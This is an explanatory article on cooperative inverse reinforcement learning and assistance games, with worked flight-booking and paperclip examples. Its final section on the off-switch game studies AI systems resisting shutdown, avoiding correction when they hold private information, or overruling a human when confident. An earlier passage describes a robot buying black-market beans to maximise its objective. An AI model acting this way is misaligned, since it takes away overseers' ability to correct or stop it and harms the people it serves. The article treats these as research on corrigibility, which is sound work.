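# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a model of principal-agent alignment

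## The principal-agent problem and the terms of the model

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of an AI system that works for a person without fully knowing what that person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set it up as a two-player game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The human player, or principal, knows the goal. The machine, or agent, receives the same reward as the principal but has to find out what that reward depends on. Researchers later called games of this kind assistance games. The model is part of research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what the people they serve intend. The terms "principal" and "agent" come from economics, where both are usually people.

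Suppose Nora asks an AI agent to book her a flight to Lisbon. A direct flight costs €350 and takes two hours, while a connecting flight costs €200 and takes seven. The first question is whether the agent knows which she would prefer, given that she hasn't said what her time is worth. The second is whether it will stop if she tells it to when it is about to buy the wrong ticket. The third is whether the airline can tell that the agent acts for Nora and may spend her money. CIRL was built for the first question and, with some further assumptions, bears on the second. It leaves out the third because it models only two players, the person and the agent. Answering that question requires credentials that the airline, as an outsider, can check.

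### Principals and agents in economics

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. Their main case is the stockholders of a company and its managers. If both parties pursue their own interests, the agent will not always act in the principal's. The principal can spend money on watching and restricting the agent (monitoring costs), and the agent can spend money on guarantees of good conduct (bonding costs). Agency costs are the sum of these two costs and the residual loss, which is what the principal still loses despite these measures.

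If a human travel agent replaced Nora's software and took a commission of 10% of the fare, he would earn €35 on the direct flight and €20 on the connecting one. If Nora values her time at €10 an hour, the direct flight costs her €370 in money and time, and the connecting flight €270. Selling her the direct flight earns him €15 more and costs her €100 more, all of it residual loss. If she can catch him by comparing fares for half an hour, which costs her €5, agency costs drop from €100 to €5. Jensen and Meckling hold that agency costs can hardly ever drop to zero.

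Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, sorts these problems by what the principal cannot see. Under hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the agent does, and the result depends partly on luck. If effort alone determined the result, the principal could work out the effort from the result. Nora sees a high fare and cannot tell whether her travel agent searched for only two minutes or fares were high that day. Under hidden information, the agent has observed something that the principal has not. If the travel agent has heard of a strike at the connecting airport and Nora hasn't, she could watch every step he takes and still not know whether it was the right one. Economists often call the two problems moral hazard and adverse selection, terms from insurance that Arrow thinks fit only special cases.

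The standard remedy is a payment rule, in which the principal announces in advance what she will pay for each result she can observe. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), which updates a 1975 article, collects cases in which such rules paid for the wrong thing. One insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, so it counted returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid policyholders complained but most overpaid ones did not, and new staff soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists earned $325 for judging an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for judging the person competent. Of 598 proceedings begun and completed there in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. Kerr has no comparison with a county that paid a flat fee, so it is unclear how many of the 570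 verdicts resulted from the fee. The insurance case is better evidence because Kerr can trace how the measure produced the behaviour.

### Incomplete contracts

A more careful contract would close some of these gaps, but no contract can close them all. Arrow points to the costs of stating a complicated contract, understanding it, and verifying which of its terms apply in a given situation, all of which push people towards simple contracts. He adds that superiors judge executives, and professors judge students, on criteria they could not have stated beforehand.

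Economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves unsettled what the parties should do in some circumstances. People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply terms that nobody wrote down. If Nora is flying to a wedding and asks a human travel agent for "the cheapest flight to Lisbon", he will not book one that lands the day after the wedding. If he did, few people would accept that he had done as she asked.

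A reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour, is incomplete in the same way as a contract. Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025), in *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, trace this comparison to Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who treated misspecified rewards as a basic problem of alignment and analysed them using the theory of incomplete contracts. A travel agent knows without being told that unwritten terms exist, whereas an optimiser works from the formula it has. On this view, researchers would have to build systems that fill the formula's gaps from the norms and institutions around it, as people do when they read a contract, because longer formulas will not be enough.

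Gaps in an objective matter more as the optimiser improves. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagines a coffee-making robot that uses a formula to rank drinks. To free money for better equipment, the robot buys beans on a black market from growers who wreck the environment. The formula has no term for the law or the environment, so this plan scores highest. He shows that such losses are to be expected when the formula omits something the principal cares about, the omitted thing competes for resources with the things the formula includes, and each further unit of any good is worth less than the last.

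Learning the formula from behaviour does not remove the difficulty. In another of his examples, the owner usually orders rich coffees but occasionally orders a light one to stay within a weekly calorie budget. The robot does not account for the budget, so it treats the light orders as mistakes and starts to serve rich coffee every day.

### An agent with no interests of its own

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keep the principal and agent of economics but remove the conflict of interest between them. In economics, the agents are people with their own desires. In AI, they write, "misalignment arises entirely from the information asymmetry between the principal and the agent", since anyone who could write down the correct reward function could program it in. The agent in their model therefore has the same reward as the principal, and it acts against her wishes only because it does not know them.

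Incentive pay serves no purpose in CIRL because the principal and agent share the same reward function. Only the principal knows that function at the start, whereas in Arrow's account the agent has information that the principal lacks.

The robot shares the human's reward without adopting her tastes as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches a person every morning and learns that people want coffee. The robot's goal should be for the person to have coffee, rather than to have coffee itself.

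The claim may not hold for present systems, because developers train large language models rather than writing their goals in line by line. Kaltenpoth and Müller find the classic principal-agent problems in firms that adopt such models. A firm cannot see what a model has learned before choosing it, and it cannot verify everything the model does afterwards. They match these problems with the classic remedies: firms can screen models with benchmarks and adversarial attacks, developers can signal quality through model cards (published descriptions of a model), and someone can monitor the output. Their paper organizes existing literature and does not test these remedies, but in it the principal is again the one who lacks information. If training can leave an agent with aims that nobody chose, a game with one shared reward leaves out part of the problem, and modeling agents with their own interests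 requires a different game.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) uses the principal-agent framework to argue that alignment is a question of governance: whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. This argument challenges another simplification in the basic CIRL game, which has a single principal and so fixes in advance whom the system should be aligned for.

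### Rewards, states and decisions over time

The mathematics of CIRL rests on a handful of older ideas, and Nora's flight is enough to show them all.

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome. Let θ (theta), the reward parameter, stand for what an hour is worth to Nora in euros, and let her reward be minus the fare, minus θ times the hours of travel. Suppose that she is either thrifty (θ = 10) or hurried (θ = 50). In units of €100, her rewards are:

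| Flight | Fare | Hours | Reward if thrifty | Reward if hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | €350 | 2 | −3.7 | −4.5 |
| Connecting | €200 | 7 | −2.7 | −5.5 |

Thrifty Nora is €100 better off with the connecting flight, and hurried Nora is €100 better off with the direct one. The two flights are equally good for her at θ = 30.

A Markov decision process (MDP) extends this to decisions that unfold over time. It consists of a set of states, a distribution over starting states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state for every state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. The next state depends only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" means. A policy picks an action for each state. The value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the immediate reward plus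 the discounted value of what follows:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Here T is the probability of moving to state s′, the sum runs over all possible next states, and V(s′) is the value of the best action available there.

Suppose only the direct flight is acceptable and tomorrow is the last day to book. Today's fare is €350, and tomorrow's is equally likely to be €300 or €450. The hours are the same either way, so they drop out. In hundreds of euros, buying now has Q = −3.5, and waiting has Q = γ × (0.5 × −3.0 + 0.5 × −4.5) = −3.75γ. The agent should buy today if γ = 1, but wait if γ = 0.9, because discounting tomorrow's payment raises the Q of waiting to about −3.4.

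### Hidden goals and beliefs

In an MDP the agent sees the whole state, but in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) some of it is hidden, and the agent receives observations that depend on the state. Nora's θ can serve as the hidden part, with her behaviour as the observations. The agent then carries a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible value of the hidden part. Hadfield-Menell cites a classic result that the agent can discard the history and keep only this belief without losing anything. POMDPs are still much harder to solve than MDPs, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead.

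Suppose the agent initially believes that Nora is equally likely to be thrifty or hurried. The direct flight then has an expected reward of (−3.7 − 4.5) / 2 = −4.1, and the connecting flight also has −4.1, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. If it asks her first and she answers truthfully, it books the right flight in both cases, and the expected reward rises to (−2.7 − 4.5) / 2 = −3.6. The question is therefore worth €50 to Nora, and the agent should ask unless she would pay more than that to avoid being bothered. This reason to ask comes from maximizing her expected reward, so the agent doesn't need to be programmed to be curious.

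The agent can often learn without asking. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Last month Nora booked the same trip herself and took the direct flight. If she never errs, her θ is above 30, which rules out thrifty Nora. But many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. If θ could be any number, her choice would leave 31 and 500 equally possible.

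People do err, and most Bayesian forms of IRL allow for this with Boltzmann rationality, a model in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s; θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b; θ))

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions b. The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks what is best for her. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect choice. With only two actions, the gap between their values is all that counts. For hurried Nora the gap is 1, so she takes the direct flight with probability e^β / (e^β + 1):

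- at β = 1, this is 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%, and she takes the worse flight 27% of the time;
- at β = 3, it is 20.1 / 21.1, or 95%, and she takes the worse flight 5% of the time.

The meaning of a β value depends on the units of reward. If the table were in single euros instead of hundreds of euros, β = 0.01 would describe the same behavior by Nora as β = 1 does here.

The agent uses Bayes' rule to update its belief from such probabilities. It multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed choice under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At β = 1, hurried Nora takes the direct flight 73% of the time and thrifty Nora 27%. If the agent initially considers the two equally likely, last month's direct booking raises its probability that Nora is hurried to 73%, and a second would raise it to 88%. At β = 3, a single direct booking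 would raise it from 50% to 95%.

The choice of β therefore determines how soon the agent stops asking. If the agent is 73% sure she is in a hurry, it would book the direct flight with a 27% chance of costing her €100, so asking her first is worth about €27. If it is 95% sure, asking is worth about €5. An agent that assumes β = 3 will stop asking too early if the person chooses as erratically as β = 1 implies.

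So far the agent has only observed Nora, but in a game she is also a player. A player's best response is the policy that earns the most reward when the other player's policy is held fixed. Suppose Nora can mark one of the two flights before the agent books, and marking costs her nothing. If her policy is to mark the flight she wants, the agent's best response is to book the marked flight. If her policy is to mark the flight she doesn't want, its best response is to book the other one. Starting from even odds, the expected reward is −3.6 in both cases. But if the agent books the marked flight when Nora is marking the one she doesn't want, it always books the wrong flight. The expected reward is then −4.6, which leaves her €100 worse off per trip, even though both players were trying to earn the same reward.

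## A robot that must learn what its principal wants

In CIRL, the principal's behaviour is the agent's evidence about her goal. She knows this, so she can choose her actions partly for what they reveal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples for the person to use. She knows how much she values paperclips relative to staples, but the robot doesn't. She works first while the robot watches, and then the robot makes a much larger batch on its own.

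### The elements of the game

Formally, a CIRL game has eight parts:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | how many paperclips and staples she owns, and which round it is |
| A^H | the principal's actions | make 2 staples, 1 of each, or 2 paperclips |
| A^R | the agent's actions | make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | her stock grows by whatever the player on turn makes |
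| Θ | the possible values of the reward parameter θ | every number from 0 to 1 |
| R | the reward function, the same for both players | θ for each paperclip, 1 − θ for each staple |
| P₀ | a probability distribution over the starting state and θ | no stock, and every θ equally likely |
| γ | the discount factor | 1, so later items count in full |

The game begins with a starting state and a value of θ drawn at random from P₀. The principal sees θ, while the agent knows only the probability of each value. In each round, the players see the current state, each choose an action, receive the same reward, and see each other's action. The next state is then drawn at random from T. θ stays the same throughout the game. In the general game the players act simultaneously, but in the office they take turns.

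The agent "receives" the reward only in the sense that the reward measures its performance. Its policy depends on past states and actions but not on past rewards, so it cannot use those rewards to infer θ. Its only information about θ comes from the prior distribution P₀ and the principal's actions.

Learning changes the robot's belief but not its objective, which is always to maximise the principal's reward, whatever that depends on. If the office robot concludes that θ is 0.2, it makes staples because each one is worth 0.8 to her. It doesn't come to value staples itself, just as the robot that learns people want coffee doesn't start wanting coffee.

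Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see a second flaw in ordinary IRL, which is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person does her task as efficiently as she would if nobody were watching, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. She would do better to explain the steps and show the robot where she keeps the spare supplies. The robot could ask what a button is for, or make a bad first cup under her guidance. In a CIRL game, nobody has to program a reward for teaching or asking, because both are worthwhile whenever the reward she later gains from a better-informed robot exceeds the reward lost during the lesson.

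*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) had already described an assistant that watches a person with a hidden goal and tries to help her reach it. The model treats the person as part of the environment. She follows a fixed policy, which need not be a good one, and the assistant looks for the best way to help her given that policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this as a special case of CIRL in which θ specifies a goal, except that they make the human a second player. The earlier model cannot represent teaching, because a person who is part of the environment has no reason to change what she does to help a robot learn. Fern and colleagues did, however, test their assistants on human subjects in two game-like computer environments, and found that the assistants substantially reduced the subjects' work.

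### What the agent has to remember

An optimal policy pair in a CIRL game consists of one policy for each player, chosen together to maximise their shared reward. Finding it requires planning for two players who know different things. This is a case of a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), a problem in which several actors share a reward but each must act only on its own observations.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013), first presented by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman in 2000, proves that solving a Dec-POMDP with two or more actors and a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and in practice the time may grow doubly exponentially. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out that a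 single agent can replace its history with one belief, but that this generally doesn't work with several actors. Each actor then also needs beliefs about what the others have seen and what they believe.

CIRL avoids this because the principal observes everything the agent observes, so she can work out its belief exactly. The only private information in the game is the reward parameter θ, which she learns at the start and which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this in Theorem 1 to prove that for any CIRL game there is a POMDP in which a single actor can earn as much reward as any pair of policies earns in the original game. This POMDP has |S| · |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of world state and reward parameter.

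The single actor is an imaginary coordinator who sees the states and actions but not θ. In each round the coordinator does two things:

- it gives the agent an action;
- it gives the principal a decision rule, which lists an action for every possible θ, such as "make 2 staples if θ is below 0.5, and otherwise 2 paperclips".

The principal takes the action that the rule assigns to her θ. The coordinator sees her action, rules out the values of θ that would have led to a different action, and moves on to the next round. No actual coordinator is needed, because both players see everything it sees and can run the same calculation.

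One reviewer of the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues submitted thought the proof was either wrong or unclear at this point, because the robot cannot carry out a rule meant for the human. The longer proof in Hadfield-Menell's dissertation makes the step easier to follow by having the robot compute the coordinator's whole choice and carry out only its own part.

There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the agent's policy depends only on the current state and its belief about θ, and the principal's policy depends only on those two things and θ itself. The agent doesn't need to remember how it arrived at its belief. The principal has to keep track of that belief, because her best action depends on what the agent has yet to learn.

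The reduced problem is still hard, because the coordinator has so many decision rules to choose from. If θ in the office example could take only the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, there would be just eleven times as many hidden states as world states. But a rule assigns one of three actions to each value, so there would be 3¹¹ = 177,147 possible rules for her single turn. With 101 values of θ, the number of rules would have 49 digits. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the coordinator generally has |A^H|^|Θ| · |A^R| actions, and that the running time of exact POMDP methods is itself exponential in that number.

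Hadfield-Menell's dissertation gives running times for a game in which a human and a robot cook a recipe that only the human knows. With two ingredients, a standard exact solver took 4.4 seconds when there were two possible recipes and 395 seconds when there were three. With four recipes, it ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory. Malik and colleagues cut much of this computation by working out the principal's best action for each θ directly, so the planner no longer has to go through all the rules. Their method solved the four-recipe game in less than 0.2 seconds.

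Even so, the problem remains hard in the worst case. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated game in which, each round, the human acts, the assistant responds, and both receive a reward. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn over many rounds, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false. Worst cases can be unusual, though. Fern and colleagues showed that their hidden-goal problem is as hard as POMDPs in general, but their proof uses cases in which the person's actions reveal practically nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. They expected realistic cases to be easier.

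### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the office job an apprenticeship game. It has a learning phase, in which the principal can show the robot what she wants, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone. Here each phase has a single action. The game is easiest to solve by starting with the robot's turn.

By then the robot will get no more evidence, so it must act on its current belief. By Theorem 2, it should act as though θ were equal to the mean of that belief. The reward in the office is linear in θ, so the average reward over the robot's belief equals the reward at the average θ. If that average is m, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 90m. The robot should therefore make 90 staples if m is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if m is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

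The value of m depends on the policy the robot assumes she is following. If she made one of each whenever θ lay in the middle third of its range, two staples would mean that θ was below 1/3, and m would be 1/6. If she made one of each only when θ was exactly 0.5, two staples would mean that θ was below 0.5, and m would be 1/4. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats it as a distinctive feature of assistance games that the change in the agent's belief depends on the human's entire policy as well as on the action the agent has just seen.

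Most apprenticeship methods assume the human is an expert demonstrator who earns as much as she can on her own turn and ignores what the robot will learn from it. An expert makes 2 staples if θ is below 0.5 and 2 paperclips if it is above. At exactly 0.5, all three actions earn her 1, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have her make one of each. The robot's best response is to run IRL. It makes 90 staples after seeing 2 staples (m = 1/4) and 90 paperclips after seeing 2 paperclips (m = 3/4). If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

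Now suppose the principal knows that the robot will respond in this way. Her choice then fixes the whole stock:

| She makes | The robot makes | Total reward | At θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

At θ = 0.49, an expert would make 2 staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would respond to the staples by making 90 more, worth 45.90, when 50 of each would be worth 50. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's. The robot then wrongly concludes that θ is exactly 0.5, but it still makes 50 of each, the best batch for her.

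Making one of each is at least as good as making 2 staples when 51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), which means θ ≥ 41/92, or about 0.446. It is at least as good as making 2 paperclips when 51 ≥ 92θ, which means θ ≤ 51/92, or about 0.554. Her best response is therefore to make one of each whenever θ is in [41/92, 51/92], whereas an expert does so only at θ = 0.5. If the robot learns that she has switched to this policy, it has no reason to change its own. For example, after she makes 2 staples, m is now about 0.22 instead of 0.25, and making 90 staples is still the robot's best reply.

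This example proves Theorem 3. In some games, if a robot responds as well as it can to expert demonstrations, the human's best response to that robot is to demonstrate in some other way. If br(π) is the best response to a policy π, and π^E is the expert's policy, then br(br(π^E)) ≠ π^E in these games. A robot built for expert demonstrations therefore gives its users a reason to depart from them, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to do so.

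Averaged over all values of θ, the expert policy earns a reward of 69 and her best response earns about 69.27. A robot that knew θ from the beginning would raise the average only to 69.28, so her best response recovers about 98% of the reward lost because the robot doesn't know θ. However, there was little to recover in such a small game.

A reviewer asked whether the result depends on giving the human and the robot different actions. In this example it does. If both could make only 90 staples, 50 of each or 90 paperclips, the best batch for her to make would also be the best for the robot, so she would have no reason to make a different one. The same holds if both are limited to her three actions. Theorem 3 still holds, since it is only the claim that games of this kind exist, but the objection raises the question of how common they are.

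### Teaching a simulated robot to navigate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested instructive demonstrations in a larger game, where the human and the robot have the same moves. The robot moves north, south, east or west on a grid. In the first half of the game, the human steers it from the middle of the grid while it observes. In the second half, it starts at a random place and steers itself. The reward of each square is a weighted sum of features, each measuring closeness to some point on the grid. The robot knows where the points are, and θ is the list of weights, each between −1 and 1.

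The robot used a standard form of IRL throughout. The humans were simulated and followed one of two policies. The expert took the path with the highest reward. The instructive demonstrator took the path τ that maximised

φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, so the first term is the path's reward. The second term penalizes straying from φ_θ, the feature totals the robot would expect from someone whose weights were θ. A robot that runs IRL with rewards of this form ends up reproducing the feature totals it has observed, so a path that matches φ_θ makes a good lesson. The number η sets how much teaching matters, and at η = 0 the formula gives the expert's path. On a map with two good areas, the instructive demonstrator visited both. The expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map.

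The experiment covered 500 randomly drawn sets of weights for maps with 3 features and for maps with 10, and each set of weights went to both kinds of demonstrator. The main measure was regret, the reward that the robot loses by acting on the weights it inferred instead of the true ones. The dissertation gives the averages:

| | Expert, 3 features | Instructive, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Instructive, 10 features |
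|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Error in the inferred weights | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations cut regret by 98% with 3 features and by 73% with 10. With 10 features, the inferred weights were nearly as inaccurate as without them, but the robot acted much better, so it evidently didn't need accurate weights everywhere to choose good paths. The robot ran the same algorithm in both conditions, and that algorithm didn't account for the fact that the human was teaching. Later models include this information.

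A follow-up varied β, which sets how rational the robot expects the human to be in the Boltzmann model. Regret under instructive demonstrations was lowest at intermediate values. If β is close to 0, the robot treats her path as random and learns nothing from it. If β is very high, the robot expects exactly the optimal path, but many different sets of weights have the same optimal path, so the human can't show which set is hers. At intermediate values, the robot can learn something about her weights from a small detour.

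These results show that teaching would help if people could teach as well as the simulated demonstrator, which knew the true weights and the robot's learning method exactly, but they don't show that people can. One of the four reviewers complained that the paper had no experiment with real data to show that the model works in practice. Another asked whether the expert did badly only because it gave a single demonstration. This is plausible because several expert paths from different starting points would also have shown the robot more of the map, but the experiment didn't include that comparison.

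### What the game assumes

The theorems rest on several assumptions about the two players:

- There is one principal, and she knows θ. If Nora has never worked out what an hour of her time is worth, she doesn't meet this condition.
- θ stays the same for the whole game.
- Both players know the prior distribution of θ. One reviewer found this strange, since the principal already knows her own θ, and suggested reading P₀ as the robot's prior alone. But she still has to know what that prior is. In the office she makes one of each at θ = 0.49 only because she can predict what the robot would conclude from two staples.
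- Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions.
- The principal never makes a mistake. Malik and colleagues note that the robot's policy from the reduced POMDP is optimal only if she always picks her best action.
- The players have settled on their policies before the principal learns θ.

The last assumption matters because policies that are best responses to each other can still be a poor pair. Hadfield-Menell proves this in his dissertation with a navigation example, and it is also true in the office example. Suppose the robot treats one of each as a slip and makes 90 staples whenever it sees it. The principal then has no reason to make one of each, so she demonstrates like an expert, and the robot's odd reading never lowers their reward. They earn 69 on average, and neither can improve on that by changing policy alone, but they could earn 69.27 if both changed together.

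Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave to future work the question of how two independent players could arrive at policies that suit each other. They distinguish computing an optimal policy pair from solving a CIRL game, because a real agent would have to cope with uncertainty about what the human will do. Their reduction assumes that somebody can program both players to follow a joint plan, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality", but they suggest that the plans might still help train people to be better teachers.

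Ananthakrishnan and colleagues take up that question for their repeated game, where θ may also change from round to round. Their human and assistant start without an agreed plan and learn separately. Over time they earn at least 63% of the best joint result, which is the most an efficient algorithm can guarantee. Halving any shortfall below that level takes roughly 16 times as many rounds, but 4 times as many are enough if the two start with a shared code that translates sequences of human actions into policies for the assistant. The assistant also has an advantage over the agent in a CIRL game because it sees the reward after every round. The human, too, has to follow an algorithm. In each round she works out what a central planner would choose based on all her past preferences, then plays her part of that plan.

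## The off-switch game and the value of deferring to a human

In the games so far, the agent could misread the principal but couldn't stop her from acting. A more capable agent might be able to stop her. An agent with a fixed goal usually achieves less of that goal if someone turns the agent off, so it has a reason to resist shutdown, even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation. Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind CIRL, sums this up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down, despite such incentives. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible system to an employee crafty enough to block every attempt to fire him.

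In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether an agent that shares the principal's reward would leave its off switch alone without being told to. They found that it would if it is uncertain what the principal wants and her decisions are a good enough guide to her preferences.

### The agent's three options

Suppose Nora's agent has booked her flight and now finds a walking tour of Lisbon with a non-refundable ticket for €30. If she enjoys walking tours, this one is worth €40 to her, and buying the ticket gains her €10. If she doesn't, she will stay away and lose the €30. She knows which it is, while the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that she enjoys them. It has three options:

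- It can act, which here means buying the ticket in a way that Nora can't prevent. This has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the purchase and wait. Nora then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. If she always does what is best for her, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The agent's reward is the same as Nora's, so it should wait.

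In general, let U be what the action is worth to the principal, and let π(U) be the probability that she lets the agent go ahead when the action is worth U. Waiting then has an expected value of E[π(U) · U], where E is the average over the agent's belief about U. If it doesn't wait, the agent can get E[U] by acting or 0 by switching itself off. The gain from waiting is therefore

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

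Δ is the smaller of two differences. The first is the gain from waiting rather than acting, E[−U · (1 − π(U))], which is the expected losses she prevents minus the expected gains she blocks. The second is the gain from waiting rather than switching off, E[π(U) · U]. For the walking tour, these are 6 and 8, so Δ = 6.

A rational principal lets the agent go ahead if the action's utility U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. She prevents every loss and blocks no gain. So if the principal is rational, Δ, the expected advantage of deferring to her over the better of acting at once and switching off, is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent gives some probability to U > 0 and some to U < 0 (Theorem 1).

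Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a classic theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. The agent learns from Nora's decision whether U is positive or negative, which is all it needs to know. An agent that is 99% sure she enjoys walking tours would still gain €0.30 on average by waiting, because she would prevent a €30 loss in 1% of cases.

The result depends on the principal deciding according to U. Suppose instead that lightning might stop the agent, with a probability of 50% regardless of what the tour is worth to Nora. Waiting would then be worth half of E[U], or 1, while acting would be worth 2, so the agent would do better to act. Soares and colleagues (2015) had earlier tried to adjust an agent's utility function so that it would allow shutdown but otherwise behave as before. At best, this made the agent indifferent between disabling its off switch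 and switching itself off. In the off-switch game, the agent has a positive reason to leave the switch working and let Nora decide.

The principal also has to know what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) finds that an agent with private information sometimes avoids shutdown in optimal play, even if the human is perfectly rational.

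### How many mistakes the agent can tolerate

Now suppose Nora gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not she enjoys walking tours. She might misread the message or press the wrong button. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 30 × e = 8 − 14e. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) simplifies the game in much the same way, with a yes-or-no belief for the agent and a probability that the human acts rationally. The more confident the agent is, the fewer mistakes it can tolerate:

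| Agent's probability that she enjoys tours | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waiting pays if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 − 14e | 43% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 − 10.2e | 2.9% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | never |

In the last row, waiting is as good as acting if e is exactly 0 and worse otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent is certain of U, waiting is optimal only with a perfectly rational principal. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a model where the agent estimates the human's preferences from her messages. If she is not fully rational, the agent has to be uncertain to keep its off switch. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, because an agent that is 99% sure still won't wait for a principal who errs 5% of the time.

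The limit is 43% because an agent that would otherwise act lets Nora stop it only as long as hearing "stop" would change its mind. If e is 10% and she says stop, Bayes' rule lowers the agent's probability that she enjoys walking tours from 80% to 31%. The expected value of buying the ticket drops from €2 to about −€18, so the agent would now rather be off. If e is 45%, "stop" lowers the probability only to 77%, and buying is still worth about €0.64, so the agent would still rather buy the ticket.

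Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is nearly certain that its task is to drive there safely. The toddler might press a button at any time, and a press would be almost no evidence of a problem with the car's driving. They write that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. In the tour example, an agent that is 99% sure would earn 9.6 by acting and 4.8 by waiting for a principal who presses at random.

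They add that the argument rests on the toddler's limited reasoning and would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. But the car can only compare its confidence with its estimate of the passenger's error rate. If its confidence is misplaced, it will overrule a sensible adult for the same reason it overrules the toddler.

### The gain from waiting in Theorem 2

People probably err less often when more is at stake, and the Boltzmann model allows for this. If β is higher for a more reliable principal, as in the earlier sections, she lets the agent go ahead with probability

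π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU))

In the off-switch paper, β measures irrationality instead, so its β is 1 divided by the β used here. Theorem 2 also assumes that the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It then gives the gain from waiting as

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(correction)

A correction occurs when the principal overrides what the agent would have done on its own. If μ is positive, the agent would have acted, so a correction is a "stop". If μ is negative, the agent would have switched itself off, so a correction is permission to go ahead. The term |μ| · Pr(correction) is the agent's expected loss from corrections if they were independent of the action's actual value to the principal.

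The other term measures how closely her corrections follow U. The slope π′(U) is how much more likely she is to say yes when the action is worth slightly more. It is multiplied by the variance σ², so it contributes to the gain only if the agent is uncertain about U. If the average slope is zero or negative, her answers don't help and the agent gains nothing by waiting.

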